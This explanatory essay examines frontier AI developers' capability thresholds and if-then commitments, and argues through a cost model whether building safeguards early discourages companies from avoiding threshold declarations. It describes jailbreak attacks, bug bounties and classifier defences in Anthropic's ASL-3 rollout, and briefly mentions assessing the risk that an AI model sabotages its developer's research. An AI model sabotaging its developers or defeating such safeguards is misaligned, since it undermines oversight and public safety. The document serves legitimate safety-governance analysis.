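# Building AI safeguards before a capability threshold requires them

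## What does a capability threshold require of a developer?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In most of these policies, the developer names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises to have stronger protections in place before it releases a model with that ability, or in some cases before it continues training one. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, then the developer must have protections Y in place or delay its work. The level of ability in the "if" is a capability threshold, and the protections in the "then" are the required safeguards.

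Crossing a capability threshold can be expensive for a developer. Strong protections take a long time to build, a finished model brings in no customers until they are ready, and some protections inconvenience users. A developer therefore has an incentive not to conclude that its model has crossed the threshold. One proposed remedy is to build the protections early, so that less is at stake in that decision. How well this works depends on what the protections are and on how the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

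### One commitment in detail

The usual example is biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky set the threshold at a model that could coach a malicious person through the work with a substantial chance of success. In his notes, he suggests that this person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

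Once a model reaches that point, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that cannot do both should not release or even keep such a model until it can. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means halting further development when warning signs appear.

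Deployment protections are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a released model. The most basic is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals, and in 2024 Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem. Developers have since added other protections. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic runs classifier guards, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous content. It exempts some trusted users from these guards and pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

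Security protections are measures to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, and can undo its refusal training with a little extra training. Even excellent deployment protections therefore do little if the weights leak. A developer that publishes its weights gives up those protections entirely, at least with current methods.

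RAND grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that Sella Nevo and colleagues set out in 2024. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs, one at SL3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's current standard for misuse risks starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Anthropic thinks that models able to help expert teams create novel weapons would call for security close to SL4.

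### How a developer decides that a threshold has arrived

Capability testing is meant to measure whether a model has the ability in question. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and ask them to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky described several substitutes. Researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the real pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model to learn where novices get stuck and where advice helps most. Far more often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology and score the answers.

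Such question sets are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. Scores can also be too low because testers prompted the model poorly or gave it too few tools, or too high because the model memorised similar questions in training.

To allow for this, Anthropic designed the tests in its first policy to trigger somewhat below the capability level of real concern. It planned to test at every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. But in an October 2024 review, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of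 that kind. It judged the resulting risk minimal.

The required safeguards come into force when people at the company judge that a model has reached a threshold, or that they can no longer rule this out. That judgement need not follow from any test result, as Anthropic showed in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and points out that both statements can be true. Nothing that Anthropic had measured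 in an existing model required it to make the declaration.

The wording of thresholds also leaves room for judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as significant, meaningful or severe. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, collects the versions in force in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's biological threshold lay where a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon. OpenAI asked whether a model gave such people "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. Google DeepMind looked for additional expected harm "at severe scale".

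Developers also differ over when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before release and suitable security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels, so that assessment and some protections begin earlier.

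Karnofsky thought in 2024 that the best models probably fell short of his biological threshold. By June 2025, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching its own High threshold for biology.

### Where the commitments came from

METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, spent part of 2023 advising on what it called responsible scaling policies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, supplied much of the thinking. In September of that year METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* laid out four components that make up the commitment itself:

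- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections, meaning the measures that contain the risk up to those limits
- evaluation, meaning the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response, meaning readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up quickly

Under the heading of accountability, METR also asked how outsiders could check that a developer was keeping its commitments and how the developer would avoid changing the policy in a rush.

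Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to write policies of this kind. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

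The name "if-then commitments" has a separate origin. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). As a stopgap until regulation was complete, they urged the major companies to specify the safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular "red-line" capabilities. Karnofsky, who credited the term to an earlier paper, built his primer around it a year later, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such commitments as a key part of developers' frameworks.

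### The pause and the ways out of it

A model may reach a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. The early policies called for a pause in this case. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's trial framework barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after protections, and further development of any whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind left itself more room, saying it would either put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional measures, such as more precise early-warning tests.

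METR saw that a cautious company might stop scaling while a careless one carried on, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the other ways of preventing that, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI included a milder version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

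Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped the unilateral pause, citing competitors' behaviour. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (one that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. The company still uses the term ASL for the safeguards on its existing models but no longer lists controls for future levels.

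Companies can still pause by choice, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also halted its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted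 the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair indication of what a developer loses while a model waits for safeguards that are not ready, whether a policy compels the wait or the company chooses it.

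### Designed, built, tested, switched on

Companies can mean different things when they describe a safeguard as prepared. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it described as non-binding, for ASL-3 deployment protections with four layers: access controls, classifiers that filter conversations in real time, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. Anthropic had designed and partly built these protections and was still developing them.

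A built safeguard works in-house, but its developers may still have little idea how many legitimate requests it will refuse among millions of users, or how long it will hold against people trying to beat it. They learn this by testing it under real use, for instance by letting a classifier score live conversations without blocking any, or by paying outsiders to attack it. Testing continues after the safeguard goes live. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks. The company compared it with the bug bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match everything the bounty hunters could find together, and Anthropic marked it complete in October, almost three months early.

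Switching on a safeguard protects the model, but it also uses computing power, blocks some requests, slows work and loses customers. Having a safeguard "ahead of need" can mean that it has been designed, built or tested, and each stage leaves a very different amount of work to do when the threshold is reached. Precautionary activation means switching a safeguard on before the developer has established that the threshold has been reached, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 in May 2025. Public statements often don't distinguish between these states. Google DeepMind reports that it applies protections before models reach its critical levels, which implies that some are already running, but it doesn't specify which ones or how strong they are.

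The distinctions suit classifiers better than security. A company can leave a finished classifier unused until a model needs it, but a rule that several people must approve any access to the weights can't wait, because the company has to enforce it to find out whether staff can work under it.

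## Why would early preparation make a developer less likely to avoid a threshold?

The company that decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold also bears the burden of the required safeguards if it has. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so people inside the company can reach the more convenient conclusion, that the model is below the threshold, without anyone lying.

Avoidance is anything a developer does to keep from declaring that a threshold has been reached. It may be deliberate, or it may come from busy people giving an important product the benefit of the doubt, but the risk to the public is the same.

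Early preparation is supposed to take away most of the reason for avoidance. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Under an if-then commitment, a model that reaches a threshold has to wait until the required safeguards are ready.
2. Building those safeguards takes months, and a frontier model can lose much of its commercial lead in that time, so the wait is usually the most expensive part of the promise.
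3. A developer that has already built and tested the safeguards doesn't have to wait. It can't get the building money back by denying that the threshold has arrived. All it still has to pay is the running cost of having them switched on.
4. If the running cost is low, the developer gives up little by admitting that the model has reached the threshold, so it has little reason to look away.

### Where the argument comes from

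No single published source seems to set out all of these steps. One has to piece the argument together from several people, most of whom helped write the early policies or advised the companies that did.

The idea that the threat of a pause pushes companies to prepare goes back at least to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that even preliminary policies reduced risk, because they created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures came too late. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explained that a company that expects to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can work back from that date to a hiring plan. He quoted Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the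 ASL-3 standard in time. He also warned that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and he later led the drafting of version 3.0 of the company's policy.

Three months after that primer, Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria for choosing thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. One criterion was that the protections should be hard to put in place. He reasoned that if quick, cheap measures can cut a risk to a low level, nobody needs an if-then commitment for it, because a company can apply the measures as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Karnofsky took the difficulty of a protection as given. But a protection that needed years of research can become quick and cheap to apply once someone has finished that research, and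 his reasoning then covers it too.

Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, came closest to making the whole argument. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) predicted that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else was doing so. He traced part of this pressure to companies that expect to have a dangerous capability while the protections are "not available or not ready". He said companies could avoid that position if researchers could speed up the work on information security. He was discussing developers that openly cross a line and blame their rivals, but a developer can also cross one without noticing.

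In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explained one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky has described the same pressure from inside the company.

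Anthropic's stated reasons for preparing early are more practical. When it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it explained that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to find out where the model stands, and that already having the higher protections on "simplifies model releases". In its full report on the protections, Anthropic added that it expected to keep refining them and wanted to get started.

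Anthropic did something similar for a threshold on AI that can do AI research. At the time, its policy required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level, including the risk that it would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot version about Opus 4, which it judged to be below the threshold, and had METR review it. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had committed to writing such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

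In these documents, Anthropic says it prepares early because measuring a model's capabilities is hard. Williams and Freund were concerned with a company that would rather not know the result. Early preparation helps with both problems, because a company that already has the safeguards in place can release its model without first answering a question that it finds difficult and has a financial stake in.

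### How a developer can avoid a threshold

The easiest way to avoid a threshold is probably to test the model poorly. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and money. Karnofsky wanted companies to give experienced researchers the time and resources to try different prompts, further training and better tools. A company that spends less on elicitation will tend to get lower scores, which it has a commercial incentive to prefer.

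Specific testing rules make this harder to do quietly. In a comment on Christiano's post, someone who had helped draft the elicitation method for Anthropic's first policy listed three important rules: testers should count a task as passed even if the model succeeds only 10 percent of the time, spend about $1,000 on computing for each task, and build tools for the model and fine-tune it on practice tasks of the same kind. Outsiders can check a test report against rules like these, whereas a promise to make a serious effort is almost impossible to check.

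A developer can also test properly and then interpret the results in its own favor. Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that this would become easier as models improved. Once models pass the easy tests, the conclusion depends heavily on how the company interprets a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance". He suggested writing down in advance the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model did well, he suggested, the company should assume a strong possibility that it had the capability.

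Painter noticed a related lapse in what companies published. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, but a company can easily publish an exploratory look at what its model can do and let readers take this as reassurance. Good hard tasks are also running out. METR had built a set of AI research tasks that took researchers from top labs eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as those researchers had in their first two hours. Painter worried that companies would keep making half-hearted cases that their models couldn't do things the models could in fact do.

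By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so those tests no longer gave much reassurance. Anthropic wrote that capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and that it had responded to this "zone of ambiguity" by applying the relevant safeguards as a precaution. AI research was harder to handle. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes how Anthropic could no longer rule out the next research threshold by its usual methods and went ahead with the release on the basis of a survey of its own employees. Mowshowitz thought that the release was the right decision and that every other developer's system was worse, but that Anthropic's system for making the decision had broken down. A survey of the people who built the product may well give the correct answer, but it is hard to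 know what would have led them to answer differently.

Timing also matters because the most informative tests are slow. Laboratory studies with novices are expensive and take months, and a company can release its model while the study is still running. The delay does little harm to the public if the company has already switched on the stronger safeguards, but otherwise a possibly dangerous model is in use under the weaker ones. In both cases, outsiders see a company that hasn't finished testing. The gaps between tests matter too, and the commenter on Christiano's post suggested that critics examine whether a model could pass well beyond a threshold in a gap as wide as the fourfold increase in effective compute in Anthropic's first policy.

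A developer can change thresholds that it set itself. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund explained, Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which was the higher one under its existing working definition. This removed the entry-level threshold and the commitment that came with it to write a case that the risks were acceptable.

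The timing of the change in definition looks bad, because Opus 4.6 had arguably been closing in on the entry-level threshold. But Anthropic had published a report written to that standard two weeks earlier, so the burden of complying doesn't obviously explain the change. A company may have good reasons to change a definition it has found unworkable. Unlike weak elicitation, a published change is visible, and others can argue about it.

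Finally, a developer might hold a model just below the threshold, which can be a safety measure. Karnofsky listed removing dangerous knowledge as one way to make a model safe to release, though he noted that it could weaken the model's general knowledge of biology and chemistry and that developers have to filter the training data before an expensive training run. The worry is that a developer might train its model to do everything except what the tests measure, or stop a few points short and release the model with no added protection. OpenAI's Critical standard closes part of this gap because, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level as well as models that already have.

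It is hard to know how often developers avoid thresholds, because successful avoidance leaves little public evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. So companies do sometimes make inconvenient announcements. Anthropic had its safeguards ready when it made its announcement, which is consistent with the argument for early preparation, but it might have been honest anyway.

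### What it costs to declare a threshold

A little arithmetic shows how much preparation a developer needs before it changes its behaviour. The trigger is the moment when the required safeguards come into force. Suppose that the safeguard takes B months to build and that the developer started H months before the trigger. H is the head start. The model then has to wait for D months, where D = max(0, B − H), and the cost of an honest declaration is:

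C = remaining build cost + m × D + r × T

Here m is the developer's loss for each month the model is delayed, r is the monthly cost of running the safeguard, and T is the number of months the safeguard stays on.

Avoiding the trigger also has an expected cost, *a*. A whistleblower or regulator might expose the avoidance, customers and staff might lose trust, and courts might hold the company liable if something went wrong. A developer that cares only about its own money avoids the trigger whenever *C* is larger than *a*.

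The numbers in this example are made up, and costs are in millions of dollars. The safeguard takes nine months to build and costs 60, spent evenly over that time. Each month of delay costs 100. Running the safeguard costs 2 a month for 24 months. Avoiding the threshold costs 100.

| Head start | Left to build | Cost of delay | Running cost | C | Cheaper choice if a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
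| None | 60 | 900 | 48 | 1,008 | Avoid |
| 6 months | 20 | 300 | 48 | 368 | Avoid |
| 9 months | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 | Declare |

Only the developer that has finished preparing declares honestly. The one with a six-month head start has cut its cost by almost two thirds but still chooses avoidance, as it would have with no preparation. With these numbers, declaring honestly costs less than avoidance only when a developer is within about two weeks of finishing. Even the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its main training run in 2026 would cost 150 here, compared with 100 for avoidance.

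The result also depends on the running cost. If the safeguard costs 50 a month instead of 2, even a developer that has everything ready faces a bill of 1,200 and will avoid the trigger. A ready developer in this example would accept at most a little over 4 a month. Anthropic described the extra computing for its ASL-3 classifiers as moderate, but computing is only one part of a safeguard's running cost.

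A developer can shorten T if it can switch the safeguard off again. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. In the example, a company that turns on a finished safeguard for three months while it completes its tests pays only 6 and doesn't have to guess whether its model has crossed the threshold.

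A developer can also lower C by promising less, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Williams and Freund saw three options for the company. It could keep the commitment and honour it, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but invoke its escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they thought was the best option. This removes m × D from the formula, so the company can admit that a model has reached a threshold without losing any months.

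Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, although no test result forced it to. Under version 3.0, the declaration mainly required the company to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. This is what one would expect if companies are more candid when meeting a threshold requires less of them. But this is only one case, and Anthropic made the declaration in a stock-market filing, where a company has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out. More importantly, a company that has weakened its promise may be as candid as one that has its safeguards ready, but its model may lack the safeguards needed to protect the public.

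### Would the developer prepare at all?

So far we have assumed that the developer has a head start, but it has to pay for the safeguard before it knows whether it will need it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that its models will reach the threshold during its planning period. It spends 60 whether or not they do, and has a 50 percent chance of also paying the running cost of 48, so its expected cost is 84.

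If the developer is certain to keep its promise, not preparing costs half of 1,008, or 504. Preparing costs a sixth as much, so the company should need no persuading. Christiano and Karnofsky were counting on the promise to work this way, as a forcing function, which is a public goal or rule that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone. Painter said he had seen this happen. Without such a policy, he said, a company's leaders tend to see model development as essential to the business and security as optional. Once they realise that inadequate security could delay their next model, they hire for it. Painter's organisation, METR, helps companies write these policies, so he isn't neutral, but he was in a position to see the hiring.

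If the developer can avoid the trigger for 100, not preparing costs it only 50 on average, because there is a 50% chance that the threshold never comes. That is less than the 84 it costs to prepare, so a developer that thinks only about money will neither build the safeguard nor declare the threshold. If avoidance costs 300, not preparing costs 150 on average, and the developer builds the safeguard. The two options cost the same when avoidance costs 168.

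| Cost of avoidance (a) | Does the developer prepare? | What it does if the threshold arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 48 | No | Avoids, and would do so even with a finished safeguard |
| 48 to 168 | No | Avoids, but would have declared with a finished safeguard |
| 168 to 1,008 | Yes | Declares, but would have avoided if unprepared |
| Above 1,008 | Yes | Declares either way, and saves the delay by preparing |

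Early preparation turns an avoider into an honest developer only between 168 and 1,008. Above that range, the company would have been honest anyway, and below it, avoidance is so cheap that the company never prepares.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because the delay gives a developer a reason to avoid the threshold as well as a reason to prepare. When avoidance is easy, the reason to avoid cancels the reason to prepare. Increasing the loss from delay doesn't help, because a developer that intends to avoid the threshold will never incur it. If m went from 100 to 1,000 in the example, the break-even point would still be 168.

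The break-even point does change with the cost of the safeguard and the probability of needing it. As long as avoidance costs less than declaring unprepared, a developer prepares when *a* is larger than the build cost divided by the probability of the trigger, plus the total running cost. Halving the build cost to 30 lowers the break-even point from 168 to 108. Raising the probability from 50 to 90 percent lowers it to about 115, while reducing the probability to 20 percent raises it to 348. A developer therefore has the least reason to prepare when a threshold still looks remote, which is when it would have to start on a safeguard that takes years to build.

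It also seems likely that avoiding a threshold is easiest when test results are mixed. If a model passed every test that anyone could think of, its developer would risk a scandal by denying that it had reached the threshold. When results are mixed, the developer can say "not yet" and defend that answer for a long time. In Anthropic's experience, models' results stayed mixed for a long time.

Yet Anthropic did prepare. Either avoidance looked expensive to the company, or it was counting something besides money.

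### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula leaves out other companies. A month of delay hurts a developer mostly because a rival may release a comparable model during that month, so m depends on what everyone else does. If all developers had to wait for the same safeguards, each would lose far less by waiting. Anthropic argued in its version 3 policy that if one pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Rivals also affect what a company risks by avoiding a threshold, because its silence stands out if competitors have declared theirs and goes mostly unnoticed if none has. Preparation can also be worth more than the formula allows if companies compete over who has the strongest protections, a "race to the top" that Karnofsky hoped for.

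The formula also assumes that the developer knows what to build. Suppose there are two possible safeguards, each costing 60, and the threshold is equally likely to require either. The developer can build both and waste one, or build one and have a 50% chance of choosing wrong. Both plans break even at 288 instead of 168. The safest choices are protections useful against many dangers. Karnofsky's example was strong security for model weights, which could well help even with risks that nobody has thought of yet.

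For some thresholds, nobody can give a number for B. OpenAI's rule for its Critical level, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. A developer can't start building safeguards before it has specified them, although it can start the research.

Small companies have a different difficulty. Painter said that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that somebody had told him that putting the required security in place could take the whole team and stop all other work. Starting early would only make that delay happen sooner, for a threshold that might not arrive. Painter proposed making strong security much easier for small teams to adopt, which amounts to cutting the build cost in the example.

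Perhaps the largest omission is that some employees care about safety for its own sake. The formula includes the harm that a dangerous model might do only if the company expects to pay for it. Suppose the developer in the example also cares about the risk to the public as much as it would about a loss of 70. Its cost of avoidance rises from 100 to 170, which is just enough for it to prepare. Employees who care about safety can also make avoidance harder for colleagues who don't. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund described it, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and ordinary employees can read the company's risk reports without the redactions made for the public. They could therefore notice if a colleague interpreted a test result generously.

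## What happened when Anthropic built its next level of protections early?

Anthropic's move to ASL-3 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer building protections before it had established that it needed them, though most of the documentation comes from Anthropic itself. The company ran or paid for nearly all the tests, and before publishing the results it removed sensitive material, including its analysis of how a person might use the model to make a weapon. Outsiders can check the dates and the wording of the policies but mostly have to take the performance figures on trust.

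### The run-up to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started on the protections well before any of its models came near the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* invited outside researchers to attack the company's "next-generation" safeguards and look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get a model to answer almost any question in a forbidden area. In October, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 and said many of the security measures were already in place. One idea was to leave fake model weights on its own systems as bait for intruders.

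Early in 2025, Anthropic described a prototype of its classifier guards in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later summarised two attempts to break early versions. In the first, 405 invited people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each.

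In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, its baseline protections, because it judged the model to be far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Sonnet 3.7 had done somewhat better on tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon, and Anthropic thought its next models might soon be near or past the threshold. After the launch, it decided to release its next top model with ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. The only exception would be if tests showed that the model needed ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted to be able to apply the ASL-3 protections before it might have to, and to start improving them early.

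Anthropic then tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 in a bug bounty run through HackerOne, a company that specialises in them, and invited selected researchers to break the classifiers. Rewards went up to $26,000, which Anthropic worked out as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes a skilled attacker 50 hours. Sonnet 3.7 was a sensible choice because a successful attack would only expose a model that Anthropic already considered safe without the classifiers. The bounty and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found fixes for all of them. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the programme ran until 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on and moved the bounty participants over to it.

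Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched alongside it, improved less, and Anthropic concluded that it was not close to the threshold. The company could not conclude the same about Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 to that model as a precaution.

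ASL-3 was probably mandatory for Opus 4 by the time it launched, so "precaution" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. By its own account, Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4. The company did choose to start early, but even that was partly company policy. It aimed to have ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It treated that level of ability as an early checkpoint on the way to its thresholds for AI research.

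Without the protections, Anthropic would have faced a harder choice in May, though not necessarily a long delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy) to approve stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject or handing those questions to a weaker model. If no stopgap was good enough, the company would have to withdraw the model or even delete its weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely. The benefit of preparing early was therefore probably smaller than avoiding a full pause, but Anthropic did avoid having to argue about which stopgaps were good enough while a finished model waited.

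Further tests might have let Anthropic return Opus 4 to ASL-2, but they were inconclusive. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, after more than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low. A developer that switches on a safeguard until its tests are finished may therefore have to pay to run it for much longer than planned.

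### How good were the classifiers at launch?

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. In its automated tests, however, the launch version blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. This is reassuring about known attacks but is weaker evidence about new ones. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

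Anthropic expected its defences to fail some of the time. It predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If those days were scattered, they would keep interrupting the user Anthropic worried about most, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, but 36 days in a row might be all that person needed. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a complete plan from the model quickly and carry it out alone, in which case one day with a working jailbreak could be enough.

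Repairing safeguards quickly therefore matters about as much as resisting attacks, and the company had prepared for that too. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, had a language model write variations on the first half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though getting it into the live product could take days.

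Anthropic had to decide for itself whether all this met the standard. The company had promised to be "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse the model. It took this to mean that it must find the most likely ways a person could use AI to get such a weapon and put significant obstacles along those routes. It acknowledged that the promise could be read more strictly, for instance as also requiring protection against unlikely routes, but argued that this would force it into very restrictive measures whose burdens would far outweigh their benefits. It added that almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak when it made the promise, and that its main aim had been to change this.

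That is a reasonable defence, but convenience can also affect how a company judges its safeguards. Early preparation makes it easier to admit that a model may have reached a threshold. The company must still decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and its launch depends on the answer. Anthropic did at least publish its interpretation, the test results and the one-day-in-ten estimate, so others could disagree.

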